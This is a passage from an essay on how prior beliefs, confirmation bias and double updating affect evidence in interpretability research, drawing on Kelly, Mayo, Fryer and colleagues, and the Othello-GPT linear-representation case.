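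Kelly then imagines two versions of Plato's character Cebes, who both doubt that the soul is immortal and hear Socrates argue that it is. The first reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw. The second also suspects a flaw, studies the argument more closely than he otherwise would, and finds a word used in two senses. Both remain unconvinced, and both would have accepted the argument without their earlier belief. But the second Cebes's prior affected where he looked and did not serve as evidence. He can cite the flaw as his reason, and it would be just as good a reason coming from someone who believed in immortality.

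Cebes is sometimes right to keep his belief even when he can't find a fault in the argument against it. Kelly allows that Zeno's contemporaries could reject his proofs that motion is impossible without being able to say where they failed. The faulty-method numbers suggest that such cases are rare because they require near certainty. Someone 99.9% sure of H would still be 99.4% sure after E, whereas the believer who starts at 90% must drop to 61% unless she finds a fault.

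Prior belief also affects how hard people look for other explanations. Kelly's main premise is that how far evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which alternatives a person knows of. Suppose a probe score has probability 0.8 if the network encodes truth and 0.05 if the probe succeeded by luck. A researcher who considers only these two explanations, at even odds, ends up 94% confident that the network encodes truth. A doubtful colleague also considers whether the wording of the statements gives the answers away, in which case the score would again have probability 0.8. If he starts with 40% for truth, 20% for wording and 40% for luck, he ends up 64% confident that the network encodes truth. The two have the same data, but Kelly counts the alternatives a person is aware of as part of their evidence in a broad sense. On that view both may be reasonable, even though their prior opinions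 affected how they searched for alternatives.

Kelly rejects some kinds of unequal treatment. Some psychologists have suggested that people may give less credence to studies that contradict their well-supported beliefs. Kelly replies that a person's final view would then depend on which studies came first. The faulty-method calculation avoids this objection because the believer and the sceptic give E the same likelihood ratio, and anyone who recomputes from the full record will get the same answer whatever order the studies came in.

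Kelly points out that scientists sensibly spend more effort scrutinizing anomalies than results that their theories already explain. How long to spend on a result is a practical question, and the answer may depend on how much time one has. But someone who knows that she has scrutinized the evidence unevenly should be less confident in the beliefs that this favored. Kelly compares her to a person whose only informant about a man passes on the bad news and withholds the good. She can reasonably think poorly of him until she learns that the informant is being selective.

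The faulty-method example indicates how large the correction might be. Suppose a researcher who hopes that H is true debugs every unfavourable result, repairs any fault and reruns the experiment, but accepts favourable results without checking them. An unfavourable result that survives this checking warrants the full ratio of 18, but a favourable one warrants only about 5, because some favourable results come from faults that she never looked for. The uneven checking does no harm if she weighs her results this way, but it does if she gives the favourable results the ratio of 9.5 that they would have warranted had she checked them too. Readers can make the correction only if the paper reports which results the team debugged.

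### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, defends an account of evidence in which priors have no role. Mayo and Spanos argue in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (2006) that researchers should infer only statistical hypotheses that have passed severe tests. In Rubin's (2025) summary, a hypothesis passes a severe test when it would very probably not have passed, or not have passed so well, if it had been false. The theory grew out of significance testing, but Mayo (2024) applies the idea to any formal or informal method of solving problems with data, which would include circuit analysis.

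In the faulty-method example, H passes if E does not occur. If H were false, E would occur with probability 0.82, so the test is fairly severe, and the believer and the sceptic must agree on that. A much weaker test is one that H is certain to pass if it is true and 90% likely to pass if it is false. A severe tester would say that this test hardly tests H, even though a believer at 90% who sees H pass can report a posterior of 91%. The same objection applies to a circuit claim when ablating another task's circuit would have done almost as much damage.

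Severe testers also consider how a result was selected. Suppose a researcher tries 20 probes on a network that lacks the information she wants, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing anyway. There is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. If she reports only a probe that passed, she has run a poor test, however high its score. Mayo uses this kind of selection to explain why, in the replication crisis, critics complain that small p-values, which mark results that chance alone would rarely produce, are too easy to obtain, while teams that repeat the studies under stricter controls find them hard to obtain.

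A Bayesian can agree with much of this. The weak test has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, so a researcher who reports that ratio beside her posterior shows that the test barely changed her belief. Selection also changes the likelihoods. If one of the 20 probes was bound to pass when the information was present, learning that at least one passed gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.64, or about 1.6. A pass from a single planned probe that was sure to detect the information would have given a ratio of 20. A Bayesian who saw all 20 scores would use all of them.

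The disagreement is about whether passing a severe test is enough. Suppose 1 in 100 attention heads copies names, and that 95% of the heads that do and 5% of those that don't pass a test for it. The test is severe, because 95% of the heads that don't copy names fail it. But in a network with 1,000 heads, about 10 that copy names and 50 that don't will pass, so a head that passes has only a 16% chance of being a name copier. A severe tester can answer that the procedure was to screen 1,000 heads and report the successes, and that it would have reported about 50 heads even if none copied names. That is a good reason to distrust the list, but an engineer who has to weigh the consequences of being wrong about a particular head on it also needs to know how likely that head is to copy names, and the severe tester's answer doesn't provide that probability.

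Severity also becomes hard to compute for broad claims, since "if the hypothesis were false" covers many possibilities. For two centuries, Newton's theory of gravity passed tests that it would also have passed if general relativity were true, because the two theories' predictions differed by less than anyone could measure. To calculate how likely a false theory was to fail, one must either weight the alternatives, which brings back a kind of prior, or break the claim into narrower ones with definite rivals. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* also shows that severity doesn't converge as samples grow unless the threshold for passing is suitably adjusted for sample size.

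Error rates and priors are both useful for interpreting a result. An interpretability team can report how often its test would have passed a false claim without referring to anyone's prior. A Bayesian reader needs that rate, along with how often the test passes true claims, to calculate the likelihood ratio. She then needs a prior to work out how probable the claim is.

### A prior over explanations

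In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues suggest, as future work, that researchers apply Bayes' rule to whole explanations of a network:

π(e | data) ∝ P(data | e) × π(e)

Here e is an explanation, such as a particular circuit, and π(e) is its prior. P(data | e) is the probability of the recorded activations and outputs if e is right, and ∝ means the products still have to be rescaled to add up to one. The prior could give more weight to sparse or modular explanations, or draw on related studies.

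The team says that when the data cannot single out one explanation, the posterior stays spread over all those that fit, but this is true only if the prior was spread over them too. If the prior halves with every extra component, and two circuits that differ by three components fit the data equally well, the smaller one is favoured 8 to 1 both before and after the experiment. A reader who saw only the posterior might think this preference came from the data. Publishing the prior alongside the posterior, or repeating the calculation with a different prior, would show that it came from the prior.

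Applying the formula requires three choices that interpretability papers usually leave implicit: which questions about the network the explanation should answer and how much each one matters, what kinds of explanation to allow, and how to measure errors. Méloux and colleagues hold that once these are fixed, there is an objective answer to which explanation is best. The prior can then be the probability that e is the best explanation of the permitted kind, without anyone having to believe that e is the one true account of the network.

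The likelihood is harder to supply. A trained network usually computes a fixed function, so an explanation either predicts its response to an intervention or doesn't. If the researcher treats each candidate explanation as exactly right, one wrong prediction reduces its likelihood to zero. Probably no candidate would survive, since circuits typically capture only part of a behaviour. She therefore has to assume how often the best explanation errs. Suppose circuit A correctly predicts 95 of 100 interventions and circuit B predicts 90. The data favour A by about 59,000 to 1 if she assumes an error rate of 10%, but by 69 to 1 if she assumes 30%. Both figures treat the 100 interventions as independent. If the prompts came from a few templates and amounted to only about 20 independent tests, the ratios would shrink to roughly 9 and 2.3.

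A researcher could also use the posterior to choose the next experiment, by looking for the intervention that would most reduce her uncertainty. For the truth probe, after the translation result, that intervention was the activation swap.

For a language model, she could not list every possible circuit, because even toy networks contain so many. She would more realistically compare a few named circuits and reserve some probability, perhaps 20%, for "none of these". She couldn't say how probable the data are under that last option, so she couldn't calculate a posterior for any circuit without guessing. She could still report the likelihood ratio between any two named circuits, because it doesn't depend on the reserved probability.

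## How confirmation bias arises and how strong it is

Ordinary note-taking can lead researchers to count a prior belief twice without realising it. A researcher interprets an unclear result using what she already believes, writes down the interpretation, and later treats her note as the record of a clear result. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) model this double updating in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*. In their model, a person uses a series of signals to learn which of two hypotheses is true. Some signals are clear. Others are ambiguous and should not change her beliefs, because they are equally likely under either hypothesis. She nevertheless counts each ambiguous signal in favour of the hypothesis she currently finds more probable, and afterwards remembers only how she counted it.

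### Ten results and two researchers

Suppose an optimist and a sceptic run experiments together to find out whether a network uses the truth information that a probe has detected. The optimist gives this a probability of 75% and the sceptic 25%. A clear result points the right way with probability 2/3, so it favours one side by a likelihood ratio of 2. Half of all results are unclear. With the order of results that Fryer and colleagues use in their own example, the two researchers' probabilities develop like this:

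| Result | Optimist, counting unclear results | Sceptic, counting unclear results | Optimist, ignoring them | Sceptic, ignoring them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 1. For | 86% | 40% | 86% | 40% |
| 2. Unclear | 92% | 25% | 86% | 40% |
| 3. Unclear | 96% | 14% | 86% | 40% |
| 4. Against | 92% | 8% | 75% | 25% |
| 5. For | 96% | 14% | 86% | 40% |
| 6. Unclear | 98% | 8% | 86% | 40% |
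| 7. For | 99% | 14% | 92% | 57% |
| 8. Unclear | 99.5% | 8% | 92% | 57% |
| 9. Unclear | 99.7% | 4% | 92% | 57% |
| 10. Against | 99.5% | 2% | 86% | 40% |

The clear results, three for the hypothesis and two against, together double its odds, so both researchers should have become more confident in it, ending at 86% and 40%. Instead they end at 99.5% and 2%, although both read every clear result correctly. If the sceptic had left out the unclear results, he would have favoured the hypothesis for a while after the seventh result.

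The order of the results also matters, which it never does under Bayes' rule. Someone who starts at 60% and sees the ten results in the order above reaches 99%. If she sees the two results against first, then the five unclear ones, then the three in favour, she ends at 9%. Correct updating gives 75% in either order.

### When a wrong belief becomes permanent

Double updating does lasting damage only if unclear results are common enough. Suppose a researcher currently believes the wrong hypothesis. Let p be the probability that a clear result points the right way, π the share of results that are ambiguous, and γ the share of ambiguous results that she reads in line with her belief. A result can enter her notes on the correct side in two ways. It may be clear and accurate, or it may be ambiguous and she happens to read it against her belief. So:

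share noted on the correct side = (1 − π) × p + π × (1 − γ)

If this share is above one half, most of her notes will support the truth in the long run even while she is wrong, and she will eventually correct her belief. If it is below one half, wrong entries tend to outnumber correct ones by a growing margin. A lucky run of clear results could still change her mind, but each wrong entry lengthens the run she needs, and there is a positive probability that it never comes.

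Suppose p = 2/3. If she reads every ambiguous result by her belief, γ is 1 and the second term disappears. She is then safe only if (1 − π) × 2/3 is more than 1/2, which means that fewer than a quarter of the results are ambiguous. If half of them are ambiguous, she is safe only if 1/3 + (1 − γ)/2 is more than 1/2, so she must read fewer than two thirds of the ambiguous ones by her belief. Better experiments let her tolerate more ambiguous results. When clear results are right 90% of the time, she can read every ambiguous result by her belief as long as no more than 44% of results are ambiguous, but when clear results are right only 55% of the time, the limit is 9%.

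The optimist and the sceptic are well past the limit, because half of their results are unclear and they interpret all the unclear ones according to what they already believe. If the network does use the information, the sceptic has a 78% chance of becoming ever more certain that it doesn't. This can happen even if his starting point was reasonable. Suppose that a quarter of the hypotheses to which he gives a 25% probability are true. If he ran no experiments and judged them all false, he would be wrong 25% of the time. If he ran an unlimited number of experiments but kept interpreting unclear results by belief, he would still settle on the wrong answer about 21% of the time.

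Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, reach a similar result with an earlier model that has no ambiguous evidence. In it, a person sometimes misreads information as supporting what she already believes, and may become nearly certain of a false hypothesis. Rabin and Schrag assume a fixed probability of misreading and do not explain it. The arithmetic is the same in both models, so at p = 2/3 she again risks this when she misreads more than a quarter of the results that contradict her belief. To prevent it, a researcher who misreads clear results needs someone else to read them, whereas one who interprets ambiguous results according to her beliefs mainly needs a way to record them as ambiguous.

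Rabin and Schrag also show that the hypothesis such a person believes may be more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a researcher starts at 50% and records five results as for, for, for, against, against. The first result was clear, and half of the later ones were ambiguous. If she takes her notes at face value, each favours one side by a ratio of 2, and she ends at 67%. But once she leaned towards the hypothesis, she would have written "for" with probability 5/6 if it was true and 2/3 if it was false, so the second and third notes each favour it by a ratio of only 1.25. She would have written "against" only after a clear result, so those notes still have a ratio of 2. The combined ratio is 2 × 1.25 × 1.25 ÷ 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.78, which gives a probability of 44%. A colleague who knows how she takes notes should therefore become less confident in the hypothesis, even though most of the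 notes support it.

### Leaving unclear results unclear

Interpreting an ambiguous result in light of current beliefs is often sensible when a decision can't wait. A researcher who has to choose today which attention head to study next should act on what the result most probably means. Fryer and colleagues prove that this policy is close to optimal for someone who cares mainly about immediate decisions, or who is already nearly certain. It becomes a mistake when she records her interpretation as evidence and bases later beliefs on it.

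The simplest remedy is to store ambiguous results as ambiguous. Someone who remembers the full sequence of results and updates on it correctly will reach the truth with probability 1. People in the model can't do this because their memory is limited, but a laboratory can keep all its raw results. It may still fail to use them if its shared documents contain only labels and conclusions.

For people who have to interpret every result, Fryer and colleagues suggest tossing a coin to interpret ambiguous results for a fixed period, or until they are nearly certain of one hypothesis, and only then interpreting them according to their beliefs. A sufficiently patient person who follows this rule can get as close as she likes to the success of someone who knew the truth from the start. But the coin tosses make her notes less reliable. If half of the results are ambiguous, each note is right with probability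 7/12 and should count as a likelihood ratio of 1.4, but she still counts it as 2. Her belief moves in the right direction on average, but too fast.

The model also predicts that people who must often commit to an interpretation will polarize faster than people who rarely have to. If this is right, a team that requires a label for every sparse autoencoder feature is at more risk than one that accepts "unclear" as an entry.

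### Measurements on a scale

Many interpretability results are numbers, so in a second version of the model the researcher estimates a quantity, such as the share of a behaviour that a circuit explains. She starts with a prior estimate and receives noisy measurements. A correct updater averages her current estimate with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. A double updater first shifts the measurement towards her current estimate, because she thinks an extreme value is probably noise, and then averages the shifted value with that estimate.

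Suppose the prior and each measurement are equally precise. After one measurement, a correct updater gives the prior and the measurement a weight of one half each, while a double updater gives her prior three quarters. After t measurements, the correct updater's prior has a weight of 1/(t + 1), which falls towards zero, while the double updater's prior never falls below one half. Most of the remaining weight goes to the early measurements. In the long run, the first has a weight of 1/6, the second 1/12, and the third 1/20.

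If she expects a circuit to explain 80% of a behaviour and it really explains 20%, she will on average settle at 50%, however many measurements she takes. More precise measurements would help. If their variance were a quarter of the prior's, her prior would keep only a fifth of the weight, and she would settle at about 32%. Some lasting bias is certain here because she adjusts every measurement, whereas lasting error was only a risk in the version with clear and ambiguous results.

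### How people read mixed evidence

The model shows what double updating would do, but not how common it is. To find out, Fryer and colleagues recruited 608 people online and asked them, on a scale from −8 to 8, whether human activity causes rising temperatures. The participants then read six short summaries of published research, rated what each one showed, and stated their belief again. They did the same for whether the death penalty deters murder. On each topic, the team had chosen two summaries that earlier readers rated strongly in favour, two strongly against, and two in between.

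Moving from one end of the prior-belief scale to the other shifted a person's interpretation by about 0.8 standard deviations, or between about one and two points on the 16-point rating scale, depending on the type of summary. The content of the summaries made more difference, with average ratings of 5.4 for those supporting human-caused warming and −3.5 for those against it. The estimated effect of prior belief was least secure for the unclear summaries, which matter most to the model. When Fryer and colleagues controlled for a full set of demographic variables, the effect in the larger of their two samples was no longer significant for the unclear climate summary and only marginally significant for the unclear death penalty summary.

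Bayes' rule recommends reading an unclear text in the light of one's beliefs, so doing that is not in itself an error. Double updating can be detected only from what people believe afterwards. The summaries were close to neutral on average, so anyone who weighed them evenly should have moved towards the middle of the scale or stayed where they were. But 23% of participants ended further from the middle on climate change, 31% did so on the death penalty, and 46% did so on at least one of the two. Beliefs became significantly more spread out on climate change but not on the death penalty. Some participants may have moved outwards only because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice on such a scale. The experiment had no comparison group that didn't read the summaries, so it can't show how often that happens.

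People shifted their interpretation mainly of summaries that agreed with them, which fits neither the model nor the usual picture of confirmation bias. Participants on the "for" side shifted their ratings of the supporting summaries towards their beliefs, whereas the beliefs of those on the "against" side had no significant effect on how they rated the same summaries. For the opposing summaries, the shift was stronger among participants on the "against" side than among those on the "for" side. Fryer and colleagues caution that these comparisons may rest on too few people. If the pattern is real, the main problem is that researchers make too much of results they like, and asking them to be fairer to results they dislike would not address it.

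An older experiment, by Darley and Gross (1983), comes closer to isolating the effect of mixed evidence. As Fryer and colleagues summarise it, people rated a student's academic ability lower after seeing a video of a playground in a poor neighbourhood than after seeing one in a wealthy neighbourhood. Some of them also watched the student answer quiz questions, getting some right and others wrong. This shared evidence moved the two groups' ratings further apart.

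Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton (2018), in *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, used indisputably ambiguous evidence. They told 255 people that two invented nations had each tested six missiles, with one success for the first nation and four for the second. Another missile then exploded near the nations' border. Before considering their records, either nation was equally likely to have launched it, but given those records, there was an 80% probability that the second nation had. Participants said whether they would change their estimate of each nation's skill.

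Someone who updates correctly raises both estimates by similar amounts, because the second nation probably launched the missile, but a success by the first would be more surprising and therefore more informative about it. In the group that answered without further questions, only 14% raised both estimates equally. Another 35% raised only the estimate for the second nation, as if they knew that it had launched the missile, and 21% changed neither. A further 12.5% raised both estimates but raised the second by more, which Dewitt and colleagues classify as double updating.

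Some of the 12.5% may not have made a mistake. Dewitt and colleagues calculate that both estimates should rise equally for nations with two and four successes, whose skill is equally uncertain. Repeating their calculation for the records that participants actually saw raises the first nation's estimate by about 2.4 percentage points and the second's by about 3.0, so it was reasonable to raise the second slightly more. The calculation does not justify raising only the second nation's estimate. Some of the participants who did so explained that it now had five successes in seven attempts.

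Asking people for probabilities did not prevent this. In two of the groups, participants first had to say how likely each nation was to have launched the missile, and nearly all gave graded answers. Where they rated the nations separately, the average for the second was 78%, very close to correct. Yet roughly a third of the people in these two groups then updated as if they were certain. This suggests that a researcher who writes "80% confident" beside each feature's label may still treat the labels as settled when building an explanation from several of them.

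Scientific training does not seem to remove the influence of prior beliefs. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) tested advanced graduate students in the sciences and surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated research reports that agreed with their beliefs as higher in quality than reports that disagreed. This can be reasonable, since the believer in the faulty-method example was right to suspect the method more than the sceptic did. Scientists make an error if they then discount an unwelcome report by more than the chance of a fault justifies, or never apply the same suspicion to reports they like.

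In an experiment with clients of financial advisers, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018, *Learning and Confirmation Bias*) found that first impressions and confirmation bias changed how much the clients were willing to pay for advice. The results support models in which people with limited memory use unclear signals to confirm what they currently believe, as a double updater does.

### Divergence without error

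People whose views move apart after seeing the same evidence may still be updating correctly, for example because they disagree about how reliable the method is. Danenberg describes limits on this defence that help to distinguish correct updating from double updating. If two people disagree about a single question but agree on how probable each result is under each possible answer, correct updating cannot move them in opposite directions. The optimist and the sceptic meet both conditions but moved apart after the second result, so at least one of them must have made an error.

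When several questions are linked, people who update correctly can keep diverging no matter how much data they see only if some false answer predicts exactly the same data as the true one, meaning the question is not fully identifiable. Two research groups who keep diverging about the same network should therefore first write down the likelihoods they are using, since they may disagree about those. If they agree on the likelihoods, they should ask whether any experiment could distinguish their hypotheses. If one could, and they have run it many times, somebody is probably misreading the results.

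This check is harder to apply to the participants in the experiments. Someone who reads a summary of climate research may have views about both the climate and the honesty of climate scientists, and the summary could affect both. Fryer and colleagues concede that no experiment can rule out correct updating, because one can always imagine background beliefs that would justify a person's final answer. They claim only that double updating explains their data more directly, and they call this judgement subjective. The responses in the missile experiment are harder to defend this way, because participants had no history with the invented nations and almost nothing else to reason from.

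### Explanations that fit what people expect

Much of the work on bias in interpretability concerns how people judge explanations of a model's behaviour. In psychology, belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable instead of by its logic. For example, people are more likely to reject a valid argument that concludes that no birds can fly than one with the same logic that concludes that no cats can fly.

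In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) asked whether this distorts the way researchers compare explanation methods. They used language models that answer questions about Wikipedia passages. One answered most questions correctly. They had trained another to give an odd answer, the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. Participants saw the question and passage, with highlights on the ten words an explanation method had scored as most important, and had to predict the model's answer. In a second task, participants saw highlights for two models and had to pick the better model. The team compared plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, with integrated gradients, which add up that sensitivity along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

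| Task | No highlights | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the accurate model's answer | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Predict the odd-rule model's answer | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Pick the accurate model over the odd-rule model | not tested | 89% | 95% |
| Pick the accurate model over a mediocre one | not tested | 85% | 52% |

Without highlights, people predicted the accurate model nearly three times as well as the odd-rule model because they could answer the question themselves. They tried the same with the odd-rule model, giving the correct answer 48% of the time and the model's answer only 16% of the time, even though they saw the model's actual answer after every question.

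A team that had tested only the accurate model would have concluded that integrated gradients were the better method. Plain gradients did significantly better with the odd-rule model, where participants' beliefs were of no use. The ranking changed similarly in the second task. Integrated gradients did slightly, but not significantly, better when one model was obviously strange. When both models behaved roughly as people expected, participants using integrated gradients did little better than chance, although the two models' accuracy scores differed by about 20 points.

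The experiment shows that an explanation can seem to work because the audience already knew the answer. If people would predict a sensible model correctly with or without an explanation, we learn little from their success about what the explanation added. The results don't show that plain gradients describe the network more accurately. The participants were online workers, and half of the comments on integrated gradients in the harder comparison complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues note that integrated gradients may still be more faithful to the model, and that engineers might make better use of them.

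Researchers who inspect pictures of a network's internal states face a similar problem. Morcos and Leavitt's *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* compares visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in an inkblot, and argues that it can reinforce researchers' biases. Researchers may unintentionally pick the most striking examples, and a vivid picture can make them feel that they understand the network even if the picture is inaccurate. The paper's main example is saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that drove a decision. These maps tend to emphasise edges, which people naturally look at, so they seem plausible even when they come from networks with random weights. In one study the paper reviews, the maps did not improve people's predictions of what a network would do, and in another they helped only slightly.

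Morcos and Leavitt argue from cases like this one and do not measure how biased researchers are. They also want to keep intuition as a source of hypotheses, provided that researchers test them. An experiment to measure the bias directly would be fairly easy to design. The experimenter could show two groups of researchers the same passages that activate a feature, tell one group that an earlier analyst suspected deception and the other that she suspected fiction, and compare their labels. To detect double updating, the experimenter would then show both groups more ambiguous passages and ask how confident they were. The experiment would also work on the language models that now write many feature labels.

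### Many analysts, one dataset

A researcher's beliefs can also affect her results before she interprets them, because she has to choose how to analyse the data. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams*, gave 70 teams the same brain scans and the same nine hypotheses. No two teams used identical procedures, and for each hypothesis, on average, about a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority on whether it held. Teams with no preferred result could also have made different choices, so this variation alone is not evidence of bias.

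Two analyses of another such experiment reached different conclusions about the influence of prior beliefs. Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies (*Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*). The estimates ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive, and the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted them. Borjas and Breznau later reanalysed the experiment in *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* and found that teams in favour of immigration tended to report more positive effects on support for social programmes, and teams opposed to it more negative ones. Teams with strong views also tended to use methods that other participants had rated lower.

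These findings are compatible. Suppose that two equally large groups of teams hold different prior beliefs, and that their average estimates differ by a third of a standard deviation. Knowing a team's group would then explain less than 3% of the variation in the estimates. Prior beliefs would be almost useless for predicting what a particular team will find, but a literature written mostly by one group would still lean toward that group's average estimate.

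Circuit researchers have plenty of room for such choices, since two circuit-finding methods can produce largely different circuits for the same task, as Li and Subramani found. A researcher who hasn't committed to one method in advance can try both and keep the circuit that makes more sense to her. Her preference will then affect the finding even if she interprets every result correctly.

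## How a mistaken prior survives the evidence

A researcher who records unclear results as unclear and commits to one method in advance can still start from a false belief. The evidence will usually correct it. If the true hypothesis is on her list with a prior above zero, and every rival predicts different results, then enough independent results will bring its probability as close to 100% as she likes. This happens because the true hypothesis predicts the results better on average than any rival, so the likelihood ratios multiply in its favour.

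Suppose a researcher gives a false hypothesis a probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. Each result that favours the truth by a likelihood ratio of 2 halves those odds. She still gives the false hypothesis 61% after six such results, but 44% after seven and less than 1% after fourteen. Some results will point the wrong way, and each of those cancels one that points the right way. If two thirds point the right way, she needs 21 results on average to get seven ahead. A researcher who starts at 99.9999% needs a lead of 20, which takes about 60 results. Her odds start ten thousand times higher, but correcting her takes less than three times as much evidence. Enough evidence of this kind will correct any prior except one of exactly 100%, which no evidence can change.

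These numbers hold only if she gives every result its full weight. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, modelled scientists who share unbiased evidence about which of two actions works better, but who treat a colleague's results as less certain the more they disagree with that colleague. Such a community can split permanently even though everyone in it wants the truth. Their real-world example is the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which each camp of doctors discounts the other's studies. If the researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival laboratory's result is informative, a likelihood ratio of 2 shrinks to about 1.14. She then needs a lead of 35 results instead of seven, and if she has no trust in the laboratory, no number of its results will change her mind.

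Even unlimited data that a researcher fully trusts will not correct her mistaken prior if her list of hypotheses omits the true one, if a false hypothesis predicts the same results as the true one, or if her method would give the expected answer whatever the network did. There is a well-documented case of each in interpretability research.

### The wrong labels for a board

When every hypothesis a researcher considers is false, Bayes' rule still favours the one that predicts the data best. Suppose she considers two circuits. One predicts that an intervention will change the network's answer in 20% of cases, and the other predicts 70%. The true rate is 50%. If she tries 100 cases and the answer changes in 50, the data favour the 70% circuit by about 800,000 to 1, and she ends up almost certain that the wrong circuit is right. She could not detect the problem from the posterior alone, but she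 could by checking how well the favoured circuit predicts the data. If its rate were right, the chance of 50 or fewer changes would be below 1 in 10,000.

Something similar happened with Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs, and any of the opponent's discs caught in a line between two of the mover's discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, not the state of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

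To test whether the activations encoded the board, the team trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer, which can combine activations in nonlinear ways, got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained network but about 25% on the random one. The team then altered the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board. The network's predicted moves changed to match the new board, with an average of 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 without the intervention. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

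The nonlinear reading was reasonable given the hypotheses considered. Suppose a reader had assigned 70% to a linear code for black and white and 30% to a nonlinear code. If the linear probes had a 0.02 probability of failing under the linear code and 0.9 under the nonlinear one, the reader would end at 95% for nonlinear after seeing them fail. Now suppose the reader had first reserved 10% for "linear, but in terms other than black and white", and scaled the other two down to 63% and 27%. If failure also had a probability of 0.9 under the reserved option, the reader would end at 70% for nonlinear and 26% for the reserved option.

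The reserved option was correct. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of whoever was about to move. Linear probes on the same network then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Suppose the network marks the mover's discs with +1 along some direction and the opponent's with −1:

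| Disc on the square | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine (+1) | yours (−1) |
| White | yours (−1) | mine (+1) |

A black disc gets +1 on half the turns and −1 on the other half, and so does a white disc, so no threshold along this direction separates the colours. Adding a second direction for whose turn it is doesn't help a linear probe, because the colour depends on the product of the two numbers, which only a nonlinear probe can compute. The linear probes could recover little more than which squares were occupied. About 53% of squares were empty, so a probe that located every disc perfectly but guessed its colour at random would have got 23.5% of squares wrong, close to the error rate Li's team measured.

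Nanda and colleagues also changed the board by adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations. When they flipped discs this way, the network made 0.10 errors per case, about as few as with the earlier, more complicated method. When they erased discs, it made 0.02 errors per case, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method.

### How a prior for linearity helped

The correction began with Nanda, who strongly expected a linear code. He writes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that his best guess was that networks in general store features as directions, and that he saw the successful interventions as moderate evidence against this. He looked for simpler features from which the nonlinear probe might have been computing the colours. While patching activations, he noticed neurons that fired on every other move. One of them responded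 to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse on even moves. He then trained linear probes on the odd or even moves alone, and they were almost perfectly accurate. The main results took him about 20 hours.

Nanda's prior affected where he looked, but the evidence he found would have persuaded someone with the opposite prior, and it did persuade at least one such person. According to Nanda, Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, had thought that the code was truly nonlinear, while Chris Olah had predicted that the code was linear and that the probe was computing on top of it. Wattenberg became a co-author of the paper that found the linear code. Li's team had also published the weights, data and programs, so neither side needed to discount the other's results.

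Nanda seems to have overrated the interventions as evidence for a nonlinear code. He suspects that the nonlinear probe combined two linear features, the turn and "mine". If so, changing the activations through that probe would have worked whether the code was linear or nonlinear, so the likelihood ratio was near 1. But he could hardly have known this before he knew what the linear features were, because "linear in some other terms" is too vague a hypothesis to estimate the probability of a result from.

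The same vagueness could protect a false belief in linearity, because a believer can blame the labels whenever a linear probe fails. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" and concede that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. If a neuron stored the square of the distance between two objects, researchers could call it either a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. In Othello-GPT, relabelling was more than an excuse, since the new labels were simple, worked on new games and gave control over the network's moves. However, we know about this case because the search for better labels succeeded, and a failed search would probably not have been published.

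Later work supports the new reading. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes for own and opposing discs work even in a one-layer network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and used an unsupervised method to recover the board layout from them with up to 99% accuracy. *MetaOthello* (2026), which studies Othello variants in which the same moves produce different boards, points to similar linear representations in other games and in networks of other sizes and designs.

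In the most recent check, Garg calculated how well a classifier would do if it knew who had placed each disc but ignored all later colour changes. It classified 80% of squares correctly, while the linear probe for black and white reached 74%. That probe's score was therefore no evidence that the network tracked colour changes. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, the same kind of classifier reached 81% and the linear probe 99%.

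The corrected interpretation can also be held too firmly. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues had reported that late in the game the legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the full board, even when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct. They suggested that a simpler circuit also operates near the end, when most of the few empty squares are legal moves. Intervening on the board representation still changed the predictions at that stage, so the two-step account is probably incomplete rather than wrong.

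### Where the prior for linearity fails

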